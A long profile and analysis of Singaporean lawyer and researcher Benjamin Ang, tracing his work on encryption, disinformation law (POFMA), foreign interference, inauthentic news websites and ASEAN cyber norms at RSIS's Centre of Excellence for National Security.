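# Benjamin Ang: from law and technology practice to cyber research at RSIS

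## Legal practice, IT management and the move to RSIS (to 2017)

Benjamin Ang is a Singapore lawyer and former IT manager who heads the Centre of Excellence for National Security (CENS). CENS is a research centre of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and think tank within Nanyang Technological University, Singapore. His RSIS staff profile lists him as a Senior Fellow. He also heads Digital Impact Research, which links the school's experts on digital technology, and oversees Future Issues and Technology (FIT), a research cluster on AI, quantum technology, space, energy and other emerging fields. His subjects include disinformation, foreign interference, cybersecurity and the rules states have agreed for their conduct online. He has testified on disinformation before a committee of Singapore's parliament. He previously worked at law firms, technology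 and media companies, and a polytechnic.

### Training and earlier jobs

Ang studied law at the National University of Singapore. He earned an MBA at Boston University, along with a master's degree in management information systems, the study of how organisations choose and run their computer systems. He is an advocate and solicitor of the Supreme Court of Singapore, which is the full professional qualification for a lawyer there. He was also once a certified administrator of Novell networks, which were common in offices in the 1990s.

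The profile lists seven jobs before RSIS:

- litigator in commercial disputes
- IT director, and also general manager, at a large law firm in Singapore
- corporate lawyer for technology and intellectual property
- in-house counsel at an international software company
- Asia director of a regional technology consultancy
- in-house counsel at a transmedia company, a business that develops stories across several media
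- senior law lecturer at a polytechnic, specialising in data privacy, digital forensics (the recovery of evidence from computers and phones), and computer misuse and cybersecurity

RSIS does not name these employers or give years for the jobs, the degrees or the admission to the bar. The list may not be in chronological order. A September 2018 biography for the Cyber Security Weekly Podcast's *Singapore insights with Senior Fellow Benjamin Ang* lists the same seven jobs, also without dates.

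In July 2017 Ang described himself as a former litigator in one of Singapore's largest firms and a former chief information officer of a multinational professional services firm. The chief information officer post could be the law-firm IT post under another title, or an eighth job. GovWare's *Benjamin Ang*, a conference biography from October 2025, also lists work as a network system administrator. The polytechnic is also hard to identify. Ang lectured on litigation and court technology at Temasek Polytechnic in July 2020, but that was years after he joined RSIS and does not show that he had been on the polytechnic's staff.

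He has also volunteered for the Singapore chapter of the Internet Society, an international non-profit concerned with internet policy and technical standards. He was the chapter's education chair by June 2016 and sat on its executive committee by July 2017. RSIS still lists him as a committee member.

### RSIS, CENS and the government

RSIS began in July 1996 as the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies (IDSS). *Speech by President S R Nathan at 10th Anniversary Celebration of IDSS* (Nathan, 2006) credits the decision to found it to Tony Tan, then deputy prime minister, who wanted a think tank to study Singapore's surroundings after the Cold War. The institute became RSIS in 2007, named after the country's first foreign minister. Tan now chairs its board.

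CENS opened on 1 April 2006. RSIS explained the reasons in *Networked Government Homeland Security Workshop*, a workshop report from January 2008. Singapore had set out a Strategic Framework for National Security in August 2004, mainly in response to transnational terrorism, and planning on that scale needed more research behind it. CENS was to supply the research, working closely with the National Security Coordination Secretariat in the Prime Minister's Office. It started with three lines of work:

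- horizon scanning, the search for early signs of shocks such as pandemics or energy crises
- social resilience, the capacity of a multicultural society to hold together after such a shock
- homeland defence, which covered transport, supply chains, health, water, food and crisis management

Cybersecurity was not on the list, but by about 2022 CENS had a Cyber and Homeland Defence Programme alongside programmes on social resilience and radicalisation. Ang's career at the centre is part of that change.

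Public money has supported the school from early on. In its 2006 review, IDSS named the defence and home affairs ministries and the National Security Coordination Secretariat among its main sources of funds, which paid for teaching and consultancy. RSIS named the same three in a report from around 2009. These statements are old and cover the whole school, so they do not show how much of CENS's own budget comes from the state.

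The school is also tied to the government through its board, which approves the school's plans and budgets. According to RSIS's *A Review of 2025* (2026), the board's members in 2025 included the head of the civil service and the permanent secretaries (the most senior officials) of the defence, foreign affairs and home affairs ministries. The board also included foreign academics and business executives.

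RSIS has described itself as an "autonomous" school within the university, which is a weaker claim than independence from government. CENS researchers do question official policy in print, but ministries whose policies they study have also been clients of the school, and senior officials of those ministries help approve its budget. A reader might therefore expect their criticism to be about how to make a policy work more often than about the policy itself. Most of Ang's early writing fits that expectation.

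No biography gives the date Ang joined RSIS, but he was there by 4 March 2016 and had probably arrived not long before. That day RSIS published *Beyond Apple vs FBI*, the first commentary on its list of his work, with a byline identifying him as a Senior Fellow at CENS. By October 2016 he was coordinator of the centre's Cybersecurity Programme.

### Apple, the FBI and the smart refrigerator

The March 2016 commentary discussed Apple's refusal to obey a US court order to disable a security feature on a dead terror suspect's iPhone. The FBI wanted to read the phone's data for its investigation of the San Bernardino mass shooting. Ang was more interested in the consequences of either outcome than in the conflict between national security and privacy, which was the focus of much of the public debate.

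If Apple lost, governments would have a precedent for making technology companies open their customers' data. If Apple won, legislators might still force access by passing laws that require manufacturers to build in a "back door", a way past the device's security. In both cases, hackers might get hold of the method through accident, deception, corruption or neglect, and use it for identity theft or card fraud.

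Two passages draw on his earlier working life. In the first, on law, Ang argued that Singapore had already settled most of the American debate. The Criminal Procedure Code obliged people to help police reach data on a suspect's computer or face imprisonment, and the computer misuse statute gave wide powers of access where national security was at risk. The argument is rather hasty, because a duty to help does not settle what happens when a manufacturer has designed a device that it cannot unlock.

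The second passage, on how people secure their equipment, is the more original part. People who distrust the manufacturer of their phone or computer can install extra security or encryption software, but owners of internet-connected refrigerators, cars or pacemakers usually cannot, and depend entirely on the manufacturer. A hacker who gets into the refrigerator may be able to reach every other device on the same home or office network, and tests had shown that a hijacked car or pacemaker could kill. This mattered to Singapore because Smart Nation, the government's programme to apply digital technology to public services, jobs and everyday life, would bring many more such devices into use.

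Ang thought the state could either require manufacturers to build tighter security, which would protect customers but hinder some police investigations, or require back doors, which would help investigators but expose customers to criminals. He called the first option "highly rational" but did not recommend a law. He suggested that governments might offer incentives for security by design, and that companies and officials needed to talk more.

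On 11 April 2016 Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister and minister in charge of Smart Nation, raised the same problem at a course Ang's employer helped run, the Asia-Pacific Programme for Senior National Security Officers. RSIS's *CENS Activities 2010* describes the course as a joint venture of CENS and the National Security Coordination Secretariat. Balakrishnan asked the officers to press for deep policy reviews on privacy, encryption and freedom of expression (Balakrishnan, 2016, *Edited Transcript of Opening Address by Minister for Foreign Affairs*). He wanted to balance those rights against security agencies' ability to investigate, but did not say where the balance should lie.

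### Cutting off public servants' internet access

In June 2016 Singapore announced a much blunter security measure. *Singapore to cut off internet access for government workers* (Liang, 2016) reported that the authorities had begun to disconnect government work stations from the internet and would extend this to all public servants by the following June. The Straits Times put the number of computers at 100,000. Disconnecting the machines that hold official email and files gives an attacker one fewer route into them.

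Ang responded within days. In a Yahoo News commentary of 11 June, *Restricted Internet access may see public servants adopting 'Shadow IT'*, Ang (2016) warned that the restriction could create new risks. "Shadow IT" is the use of services that an employer has not approved, such as a personal Dropbox or Google Drive account. People turn to it when the approved tools slow them down, and official documents then end up in places that the security team cannot see. Ang recommended that public bodies either approve such tools or provide secure and convenient alternatives. His warning, which one would expect from a former IT director, came before most public servants had lost their access.

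Nine days later he wrote about the same plan for the Straits Times, with a different emphasis. In *Sending the Right Message About Internet and Security*, Ang (2016) noted critics' complaint that the policy contradicted the Smart Nation programme, but countered that cybersecurity experts supported it and that banks and the military already separated their sensitive systems in this way. He added that segmentation was one of several means of protection and that the country still had to prepare its response to breaches. The two articles are compatible, because separation can be sound engineering and still fail if staff work around it. But Ang does not ask in either article whether the government should have chosen something less drastic for all its employees at once.

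### Who is responsible for security

Preparation for breaches became the main theme of two articles Ang co-authored later that year. The first, *Smart Nation, But will We Be Secure?* (Jayakumar and Ang, 2016), followed the launch of Singapore's national cybersecurity strategy in October 2016. Ang and Shashi Jayakumar, then head of CENS, welcomed the strategy. They wrote that Singaporeans had relied on the state for physical security for decades and now tended to expect the same protection online. The government would secure its own networks and work with companies in critical sectors such as energy, banking, healthcare and transport, but national authorities alone could not guarantee online security.

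Norman Vasu, the centre's deputy head, and Ang carried this further in December 2016 in RSIS's *Society, Technology and National Security*. They argued that no defence would stop every attack, so the country should train for failures. Communities could rehearse for cyberattacks as they already did for fires. Businesses could practise their response to a breach and maintain backup systems, while the state coordinated. They were particularly worried about a slow decline in services that people took for granted, combined with false news to stir up discontent. The advice is practical, but the article does not estimate the cost of the drills and backups or identify who would pay for them.

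### Encryption and public safety

Ang returned to encryption in July 2017, and this time he took a side. The occasion was INTERPOL World, a congress and trade exhibition in Singapore for police forces and security companies. Ang and other RSIS staff edited its book of essays, Cheong, Abdul Rahman and colleagues' *INTERPOL World 2017 Congress Reader* (2017), to which he contributed two pieces.

The first introduces the law on mutual legal assistance. Criminals in one country can rob victims in another without leaving home. Many states have extended their criminal law to cover this, but police still need the other state's help to obtain evidence and suspects. Treaties such as the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime oblige members to cooperate, and bilateral agreements provide for the quick preservation of computer data, which is easily destroyed. Ang also explained that a state may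 refuse to help if the offence is political, if the act is not a crime under its own law, or if the request would harm its sovereignty or security.

In the second essay, Ang considered whether stronger or weaker encryption better serves public safety. He began with the case for weaker encryption. Minutes before carrying out the Westminster attack in London, Khalid Masood apparently sent WhatsApp messages that not even the company could read. Police had long been able to tap telephones and open letters, and officials wanted the same power over encrypted messages, subject to a warrant.

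He gave three replies. Weak encryption would not stop terrorists, because they could switch to other strongly encrypted apps and some did not use encryption at all. The Paris attackers, for example, had used prepaid phones and an ordinary text message. Weak encryption would also expose everyone else, because hackers and hostile governments would eventually use any opening made for one government. Ang cited the WannaCry ransomware, which used vulnerabilities stolen from the US National Security Agency and hit organisations in more than 150 countries. Finally, attackers look for the weakest point in a network. Thieves had obtained the bank statements of Standard Chartered's wealthiest clients from the company that printed them, whose server was less secure than the bank's. He concluded that, with the technology of the day, governments should encourage stronger encryption.

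The second reply is the strongest. WannaCry showed that a well-resourced agency could lose control of its own tools, although it did not involve a back door in encryption. The first reply is less complete. Determined terrorists can change apps, but many ordinary offenders use whatever is on their phone, and Ang did not discuss the investigations that police would lose in those cases. He also claimed that anyone able to break into encrypted communications could forge them, but this is not always true because a system can use separate keys for secrecy and proof of identity.

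The essay takes a firmer position than the previous year's commentary. Ang criticised calls for access by the leaders of France, Britain, the United States and Australia, but did not mention Singapore's own powers to compel access, which he had described in 2016.

### The post at OC Queen Street

Ang has also remained in legal practice. The page *Benjamin Ang*, from the international law firm Osborne Clarke, lists him as Special Counsel, Cyber Law and Policy, at OC Queen Street LLC in Singapore, alongside his fellowship at CENS. His practice areas there are intellectual property, cybersecurity, data protection, technology and media.

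The page is undated and gives no start date for the appointment, but it describes him as leader of the Cyber and Homeland Defence Programme. In July 2017 his biography still called the team the Cyber Programme and mentioned no current law firm, so the page is probably later than that, and the appointment may be too.

He still seems to hold the appointment. The Best Lawyers directory entry *Benjamin Ang* lists OC Queen Street as his current firm and shows him as recognised in media law and telecommunications law since 2026. This is almost certainly the same person, because the name, city and firm match and the Osborne Clarke page includes media law among its practice areas. His RSIS profile does not mention the post. This work is relevant to his policy writing because he both comments publicly and offers legal services on data protection and cybersecurity law.

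## Disinformation and foreign interference (2017 to 2026)

In the RSIS commentary *Clickbait, Fake News and Role of the State* (February 2017), Ang and Eugene Tan, a colleague at CENS, asked whether the state was the best body to fight fake news. They began with the motives of the people who produce it. Some want advertising revenue from "clickbait", sensational material that draws visitors to a website. Others work for hostile states, hold personal grudges or believe in conspiracy theories. Social media spreads fake news faster because its software shows people more of what they already like.

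Tan and Ang found a weakness in every remedy they considered. Technology companies relied partly on outside fact-checkers, who faced accusations of bias. Most readers, whatever their education, had difficulty telling fake news from fact. Laws on defamation or sedition had little effect on publishers abroad. A government that claimed to be the only source of truth might lose its citizens' trust. They recommended a partnership between government and private bodies, along with more open and timely official information, but did not say who should do what.

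The government was already planning a law against fake news. On 19 June 2017 K. Shanmugam, the home affairs and law minister, announced that it would follow in 2018 (Seow and Salleh, 2017, *Laws to tackle fake news likely out next year*).

In January 2018 Vasu, Ang and colleagues (2018), in *Fake News*, sorted the problem into five types:

- disinformation campaigns that undermine national security
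- misinformation for domestic political ends
- non-political misinformation that goes viral
- falsehoods for entertainment
- falsehoods for financial gain

Ang's evidence to Parliament two months later concentrated on the first type.

### Evidence to the Select Committee

Parliament had appointed a Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods. The government uses "deliberate online falsehoods" to mean false statements that people spread online knowing they are false. Parliament received Ang (2018), *Written Representation 135*, on 7 March, when he was coordinator for cyber and homeland defence at CENS, and he gave oral evidence on 27 March.

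His main subject was the information operation, a planned campaign, often by a state, to influence a population through true, false or misleading material. In an interview that month, published in RSIS's *Why Fake News is Getting Harder to Spot* (2018), he said a country can use information operations to destabilise another by dividing its races, religions or economic classes. According to the Parliament of Singapore's *Summary of Evidence* (2018), he told the committee that such operations can exploit "slow-burn issues" as harmful as any sudden crisis. A false story may be only a decoy within a longer plan.

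The operators do not have to be officials either. Jayakumar of CENS told the committee about an industry that sells hacking, smear campaigns and disinformation. The home affairs ministry later cited that testimony in *Annexes for Minister's 2R Speech*, supporting material for its 2021 bill on foreign interference.

Ang proposed an independent body of experts from outside government to help assess whether a falsehood belonged to a larger operation, according to RSIS's *Pattern of Denial, Inaction by Tech Firms, Says US don* (2018). Officials need to know this before they respond because a story may be a decoy. If the falsehood was part of a larger operation, the government should respond strategically, which might mean leaving some stories alone for a time.

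For cases that did need action, he told the committee that the government could compel platforms to publish an official correction while the original story stayed online. It could also order a platform to take a story down, provided that the courts could review the order. He accepted that some legislation would be necessary at some point, but wanted it to include checks and balances. This went further than his 2017 commentary with Tan, which had stressed the limits of state action.

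He also told the committee that a law might fail because people could circumvent it, and because people who create falsehoods could cite a take-down as proof that the government is suppressing the truth. His other proposals, which needed no new powers, were prompt official information, independent fact-checking, media literacy, and social norms against sharing unchecked stories.

### The case against a new law

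Several witnesses on the same day opposed new legislation or wanted very little of it. Howard Lee preferred fact-checking bodies and independent councils. Even if a falsehood could incite violence, he would have left the post online and published an advisory with the facts. Kirsten Han, a freelance journalist, thought the government's existing powers were enough, although she later accepted that an elected government could have a take-down mechanism.

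Ngiam Shih Tung of the human rights group Maruah, giving his personal view, said Singapore could apply its existing laws or modify them slightly. Jolovan Wham of the Community Action Network said he saw no evidence that deliberate online falsehoods were a major issue in the country.

Cherian George, an academic, took a position between these witnesses and the government. He thought law should not usually be the first resort, and warned that a broad statute could catch legitimate speech or backfire. But he accepted in principle that the law might have gaps. His warning that a statute could backfire is similar to Ang's point about suppression.

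These accounts come from Parliament's summary, which more than once contrasts the critics' views with a poll in which 92 per cent of respondents wanted more effective laws to make publishers remove or correct fake news. The poll is evidence of public support, but it does not settle Wham's question about the size of the problem or George's about the reach of the law.

### From the evidence to POFMA

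The committee considered 169 written submissions and heard 65 individuals and organisations. Its members unanimously made 22 recommendations, including new legislation, in the Parliament of Singapore's *Report of the Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods*. They replied to Wham that they had received evidence that states had carried out information operations against Singapore, though outsiders cannot assess the evidence given in private.

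Parliament passed the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) in 2019. MDDI (2024), the digital development ministry, told Parliament that a minister can issue a correction direction if someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and the minister thinks a direction is in the public interest. The person need not have known that the statement was false, so the power covers honest mistakes as well as the deliberate falsehoods that the committee was set up to study.

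| Ang's evidence | The committee's report | POFMA |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms carry official corrections | Powers to increase people's exposure to corrections | Correction notices are the main tool |
| Executive take-down orders, with judicial review | Powers that take effect within hours, with safeguards for due process | Ministers issue directions; recipients must ask the minister to reconsider before they can appeal to the High Court |
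| Independent experts help judge whether a story belongs to an operation | A possible fact-checking coalition led by media organisations | No independent body; the minister decides |
| A strategic response, in which some stories go unanswered | A national strategy against state-sponsored disinformation | Ministers may hold back, but the test concerns single statements |
| Media literacy and open official communication | Recommendations on both | Outside the Act |

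The closest match is on corrections. According to the POFMA Office, which administers the Act, the recipient of a correction direction usually puts a notice against the original post with a link to the government's clarification, so that readers can see both versions. Ang had described much the same method in 2018, but so had the National Library Board, whose representatives told the committee that the truth should appear alongside the falsehood. The government had also announced a law nine months before he testified, so the resemblance does not show that he shaped the Act.

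The differences are mostly about who decides. Ang's expert body would have provided some independent judgement before a minister acted against a story. Under POFMA, the courts provide the outside check, but only after the minister has acted and on narrow grounds. On appeal, the High Court can set aside a direction if, for example, the statement was true or was not a statement of fact, but the Act does not list the minister's view of the public interest among the grounds.

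In *Three issues to consider in drafting policies to tackle disinformation* (Ang and Vasu, 2018), a newspaper article of 28 September 2018, Ang and his colleague Norman Vasu suggested judging the committee's report by whether its recommendations could achieve the outcomes the committee had set for itself.

### How well POFMA works

Ang returned to the Act shortly after its fifth anniversary. In *How Effective is POFMA in Battling Online Falsehoods?*, Ang and Zhang (2024) reported on a 2023 CENS survey with 1,004 responses, some of them incomplete. More than half of respondents agreed that POFMA was effective in preventing the spread of online falsehoods, but only slightly more than a third thought it stopped people from creating them. The researchers also showed respondents ten real uses of the Act. In each case, more than 80 per cent believed the official clarification over the original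 post.

Ang and Xue Zhang concluded that POFMA was "fit for purpose". The survey only partly supports this, because it measured opinions of the law, and most people cannot observe how far a false post spreads with or without a correction. A better test would compare the spread of similar posts before and after a direction. The figures on belief are more useful, because they suggest a correction persuades most people who read it. But respondents had the clarification in front of them, while many people who see a false post may never see the notice. The article also does not explain how CENS chose the respondents.

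The authors mentioned criticism of POFMA in one sentence, noting the complaint that it curtails free speech and undermines independent thought. A case from August 2023 shows the objection more clearly. The leader of the opposition asked in Parliament why Asia Sentinel, a news website, had to carry a correction on its main page as well as on the article, and whether the government treated all sites alike (Leader of the Opposition, *Inclusion of POFMA Correction Direction on Main Page of Asia Sentinel Website*, 2023).

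The following month a minister in the Prime Minister's Office ordered a correction from East Asia Forum, which publishes policy analysis, over an article on political scandals. The disputed passages dealt with the independence of the anti-corruption bureau and the prime minister's handling of certain matters, according to the POFMA Office's *Issuance of Correction Direction Under the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation* (2023). In such a case the executive is correcting commentary about itself. The survey was not designed to answer whether ministers should have that power, and trust in corrections on health rumours, for instance, does not settle the question.

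Ministers have mostly used the milder powers. The Singapore Government's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 31 Mar 2026* (2026) lists 92 cases, with 146 correction directions and five orders blocking access to online locations, but no direction to stop communicating a statement. Ang and Zhang counted 66 cases and 114 correction directions by the end of June 2024.

### Foreign interference and the 2021 law

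Ang and other CENS researchers also tried to define where legitimate foreign influence ends. He co-edited two collections, *DRUMS* (2019) and *Disinformation and Fake News* (2020), which cover Singapore's experience alongside that of other countries. DRUMS stands for distortions, rumours, untruths, misinformation and smears. CENS also uses the name for an annual conference, which drew 230 participants in October 2025.

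In March 2020 Ang and five colleagues published *Cases of Foreign Interference in Asia*. *Networks of Inauthentic News Sites and the Risk of Hostile Information Campaigns* (Ang and Leong, 2024) reuses a framework from that report. Countries generally accept open influence, such as cultural programmes, public diplomacy, advertising or an article under its author's name. They object when a foreign actor uses information deceptively and in a coordinated way to disrupt their politics, which Singapore calls a hostile information campaign. The 2020 report's examples included secret funding of media and the use of automated social media accounts.

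A second CENS report, from April 2020, formally defined such campaigns, but Ang did not co-write it. The definition covers covert or coordinated attempts to manipulate public sentiment and harm national interests. Unlike POFMA, it does not require the information to be false.

The government introduced the Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act, or FICA, in 2021. The Act lets the home affairs minister require technical information from website hosts and have material blocked if the minister suspects that someone published it for a foreign principal. The minister can also act before publication, but only if someone is preparing such activity with the necessary intent. The ministry first used the law against social media accounts in July 2024, when it ordered platforms to block 95 of them.

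### Websites posing as local news

By then Ang and Dymples Leong, another CENS researcher, were studying websites that pose as local news outlets. One operator can run dozens of them, fill them with harmless lifestyle stories and add political material when useful. Readers who see the same story on several sites may think it has been confirmed.

For their first study, on networks, Ang and Leong used open-source investigation, which relies on records and tools available to the public. They checked when each web address was registered, which server hosted it, which other sites used that server and where the images came from.

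The first network consisted of five sites whose names suggested news outlets in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Turkey. One, zaobaodaily.com, resembled the name of Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper. All five shared an internet address in Hong Kong, and some of their images came from a server registered to Shanghai Haixun, a public relations company. Mandiant, an American cybersecurity firm, had connected Haixun to a group of 72 such sites in 2022.

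The second network belonged to SeaPRwire, a news distribution agency with no business registration in Singapore and no clear owner. The executive summary lists four of its sites. The main analysis opens with three, only one of which is in the summary. An appendix lists 25 web addresses.

Most of the material that Ang and Leong counted was advertising. Company press releases and similar items made up 64 per cent of one Haixun site and 74 per cent of one SeaPRwire site. Some of the rest promoted China or criticised the United States. Mandiant read such articles as part of a political campaign, but Ang and Leong suggested that a Shanghai company copying news in bulk from Chinese state media would produce the same mixture. They could not tell which explanation was right, and described their evidence as circumstantial.

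That caution is sensible because unrelated customers often use the same hosting company, so a shared address is weak evidence of common ownership. The image server is stronger evidence, since it leads to a named firm. The sites also had little traffic, so the threat lay in what someone might do with them later. At the 2025 conference, Clint Watts of Microsoft argued that Chinese disinformation gets a lot of media coverage but has had no great impact, and that China's openly run state media have had more (as summarised in RSIS's *DRUMS 2025* (2026)).

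The second study, *Inauthentic Local Lifestyle and News Websites and the Challenge for Media Literacy* (Ang and Leong, 2024), compared four sites that covered Singapore: Mothership, The Independent, The Online Citizen and Alamak.io. Ang and Leong applied the National Library Board's media literacy test, in which readers check the source, understand the content, research other accounts and evaluate bias. The first three disclosed their owners and named their writers, but Alamak.io did not disclose its owner and rarely named an author. Alamak.io had about 2,700 visits a month, compared with 7.4 million for Mothership.

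Technical records linked Alamak.io to a server in Estonia and to 5+1 Media, a Russian communications agency. The Russian ambassador to Singapore had written five of its articles. Detection software rated several others as almost certainly written by AI, although such software can be wrong. Ang and Leong could not identify who owned or funded the site, and found no clear evidence that anyone was using it to manipulate opinion.

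On 22 October 2024 the government ordered internet providers to block ten sites. All ten sites listed in The Star's *Singapore blocks 10 unauthentic websites set up by foreign actors* (2024) also appear in the two CENS studies. The next day, Ang and Leong wrote that their team had been watching dozens of such sites before the order. It is unclear whether the ministry used the team's findings or both followed the same leads from Mandiant and others.

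Ang and Leong had advised watching Alamak.io in case it began to cover Singapore's politics. By the regulator's account, the site had already done so. ContentAsia's *Singapore blocks 10 websites* reported that the regulator had found a commentary on the site falsely alleging that Singapore let other countries conduct biological warfare research on its territory.

The government used the Broadcasting Act to block the sites, and the second study helps explain why. FICA's blocking power depends on suspected activity for a foreign principal, and its power to act early depends on a person's intent. Both are hard to establish when nobody knows who runs a site. Ang and Leong suggested stronger powers to identify owners, and perhaps a lower threshold for action. They added that a threshold seen as too low would raise fears of abuse and weaken the law. In *How a Network of Inauthentic Websites Could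 Be a Threat to Singapore*, their commentary of 23 October, Ang and Leong (2024) called the block prudent, though they had detected no campaign against Singapore on the sites.

### The return of Alamak.io

Three days after the block, someone created Asianews.io. In *Blocked but Not Gone*, Leong and Ang (2025) argued that it probably had the same operators as Alamak.io. The new site used the same internet address as Alamak.io and had copies of its articles, including pieces by the Russian ambassador. Its oldest article was dated March 2023, more than a year before the site existed. RSIS's *ANNEX* to the commentary shows that both sites also had the same identification number for Yandex Metrika, a Russian service that measures web traffic. The shared number is the best evidence, because such a number normally belongs to one customer's account.

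Leong and Ang still judged the block effective, since the new site covered Southeast Asia in general and no longer posed as Singaporean. Their judgment is plausible but rests on one site that had few readers in the first place. They also found that Asianews.io did not appear to break any Singapore law.

The government blocked six more sites in April 2026, again under the Broadcasting Act. It had identified them in 2024 and 2025 and said it needed the time to investigate. None had taken part in an active campaign against Singapore, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore blocks six suspected foreign-linked websites posing as local news outlets* (2026). Blocking alone is a slow remedy because a new site can appear within days.

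### Fact-checking in English

Ang's most recent argument concerns audiences that official corrections may not reach. In *The Trouble When Fact-Checking is In English and Social Media Isn’t*, Ang (2026) described a wave of Chinese-language videos on YouTube and TikTok claiming that Singapore's leadership was in turmoil. With AI tools, a producer can make a 20-minute video for one or two US dollars. Ang's team found channels that used the same script word for word. The makers might want political influence, advertising income or an audience to defraud later. The videos were misleading but not clearly illegal.

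Ang was concerned that researchers and platforms monitor English far more closely than Mandarin, Malay or Tamil, Singapore's other official languages. A dry press release in English may never reach someone who has watched an exciting video in Mandarin. If it does, the video's makers can present it as an English-speaking elite's attempt to suppress the truth. Ang had given the committee a similar warning in 2018, but now he tied it to language and class.

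He proposed that fact-checkers work in more languages, with the help of AI models developed in Asia, and that trusted members of each community answer false claims on the platforms where they circulate, such as WhatsApp and WeChat. The second proposal fits what Sahana Udupa, a media anthropologist, told the 2025 conference about propaganda in WhatsApp groups. She said members feel obliged to affirm and pass on a message from someone they trust, especially an older relative. A correction from a group member might benefit from the same trust, though a younger member could find it awkward to give one.

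Ang does not say how many people watched the videos or believed them. Singapore could find out fairly cheaply by repeating the 2023 POFMA survey in all four official languages and comparing the answers.

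## Cybersecurity policy, United Nations talks and the training of officials (2018 to 2026)

By May 2018 Ang headed the Cyber and Homeland Defence Programme at CENS. He held that post when he and Raska wrote a briefing on cybersecurity in Southeast Asia for the Paris think tank Asia Centre (Raska and Ang, 2018). The region had a lot to protect, since forecasters expected its digital economy to reach US$200 billion by 2025.

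The programme combined research with teaching and some diplomacy. CENS's *Cybersecurity Policy Research*, a list of work from 2016 to 2018, includes Ang's newspaper articles on cybersecurity law and on the defence ministry's plan to engage "white hat" hackers, who look for weaknesses with the owner's permission. It also includes a paper by his colleague Eugene EG Tan, who argued that a small state can do little to deter cyberattacks because the technology is cheap and attackers are hard to identify and punish. Such a state has good reason to want rules that other states accept in advance, and much of Ang's later work is about them.

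Ang also worked on protecting operational technology and industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery such as pumps and turbines. RSIS lists among his publications a February 2021 policy report on these systems. The report recommended technical and policy measures for managing the risk of attacks, which can cut off water or power. In November 2023 he took part in a consultation by Singapore's Cyber Security Agency on its national plan for operational technology.

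### Rules for Southeast Asia

Cyber norms are voluntary, non-binding rules that states have agreed for their conduct in cyberspace. The main set is a list of eleven that a United Nations group of government experts recommended in 2015. Under these norms, states should, among other things:

- not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber activity
- not damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law
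- respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack
- take reasonable steps to protect the technology supply chain
- report vulnerabilities responsibly

The experts' talks stalled in 2017 without agreement on how to put the norms into effect. In 2018, ASEAN's cybersecurity ministers agreed in principle to subscribe to all eleven norms and asked Singapore to propose a way to coordinate the region's cyber policy.

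In *Next Steps for Cyber Norms in ASEAN*, an RSIS commentary published on 22 October 2018, Ang argued that ASEAN should move quickly and work from the UN's eleven norms rather than wait for the larger states. ASEAN's members already differed in wealth, priorities and technical skill, he said, and a growing list of rival norms would make agreement harder still. ASEAN could consider any norms the UN added later. He also thought regional rules mattered because most cyber conflicts and misunderstandings occur between neighbours, though he gave no figures for this.

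He doubted that the UN would reach a new consensus soon, because the major powers did not agree on what they were negotiating. He said that countries such as the United States, Japan and Singapore understood cyberspace as hardware and software, while China and Russia also included the content that people exchange. Singapore does not fit neatly into this division, since it was then preparing a law against online falsehoods, on which Ang had given evidence seven months earlier.

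His forecast was also too pessimistic, as a UN working group open to all states adopted a report by consensus in March 2021. But his advice did not depend on the forecast, since the eleven norms remain part of the UN framework and ASEAN lost nothing by starting early. ASEAN was slow, however, taking six years to get from the ministers' agreement in principle to a finished guide to carrying out the norms.

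Besides the norms, states also have legal duties. Tan and Ang (2022), in *ASEAN Ambiguity on International Law and Norms for Cyberspace*, argued that ASEAN accepts that international law applies online but has not specified how. They warned against treating this as a failure to keep up with the European Union. EU members share advanced laws, whereas ASEAN is based largely on geography and mutual benefit. Its governments value sovereignty and non-interference but avoid defining sovereignty, because a vague position leaves them more room in foreign and domestic policy.

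This is a convincing account of why governments stay vague, but the flexibility they keep also creates uncertainty. If one state's spies copy files from a neighbour's ministry without damaging anything, and neither government has said whether that violates sovereignty, the victim has no agreed standard to appeal to and the spying state cannot tell how the victim will react. Small states, which depend most on rules, may lose more from this than large ones.

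Ang wrote about the position of small states in "Small States Learn Different Survival Lessons" (2022), an article in the American journal *The Cyber Defense Review*. He and Tan returned to the subject in "Cyber Diplomacy in Singapore and ASEAN", a chapter of Salvi, Tiirmaa-Klaar and Lewis's *A Handbook for the Practice of Cyber Diplomacy* (2026). RSIS dates the chapter to 2025, and Ang and Tan wrote it before the UN talks of 2021 to 2025 ended.

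They argued that Singapore cannot resist pressure from large powers by economic or military strength, so it uses diplomacy to gain influence and to support rules that protect every state's sovereignty. It also has reason to cooperate with other states because it depends on digital business and cyber threats cross borders. Much of the chapter describes how Singapore brings other governments together. When ASEAN's annual conference of cybersecurity ministers began in 2016, most members had no minister for the subject, so Singapore let them send more than one minister until they had decided who was responsible.

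Ang and Tan acknowledged the obstacles. Singapore and Malaysia have national strategies and agencies for cybersecurity, while Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos lack money, infrastructure and skilled staff. Singapore also has to balance its security partnership with the United States against its trade with China. They suggested that Singapore could host talks between the two countries on cyber conflict, building on a forum for American and Chinese scholars that RSIS held in April 2024. They took some hope from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on nuclear controls despite deep mistrust.

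One weakness of the comparison is that a cyber agreement would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles. At a UN meeting in July 2026, a speaker from the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a private mediation organisation, said that observers can count guns and follow troops but cannot watch computer code, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

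The chapter is also generous to Singapore's officials and relies heavily on government speeches and press releases. Ang and Tan describe many meetings, plans and centres, but do not show that a norm has changed any government's behaviour. *After the Checklist*, published by APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security specialists, pursues this point. It credits ASEAN with turning political commitments into practical tools, but argues that norms mean little if the region cannot establish who broke them. It proposes that willing members pool their forensic skills and begin by identifying criminals and proxy groups. This is a sensible place to start, because naming a fellow member would conflict with the principle of non-interference that Tan and Ang described.

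### Training officials

A government that agrees to a norm also needs the means to carry it out. To answer a neighbour's request for help, for example, it needs an office ready to receive the request and technicians ready to act on it. The UN-Singapore Cyber Programme held workshops where ASEAN officials discussed what each norm requires in policy, operations, technology, law and diplomacy. CENS supplied trainers for the workshops.

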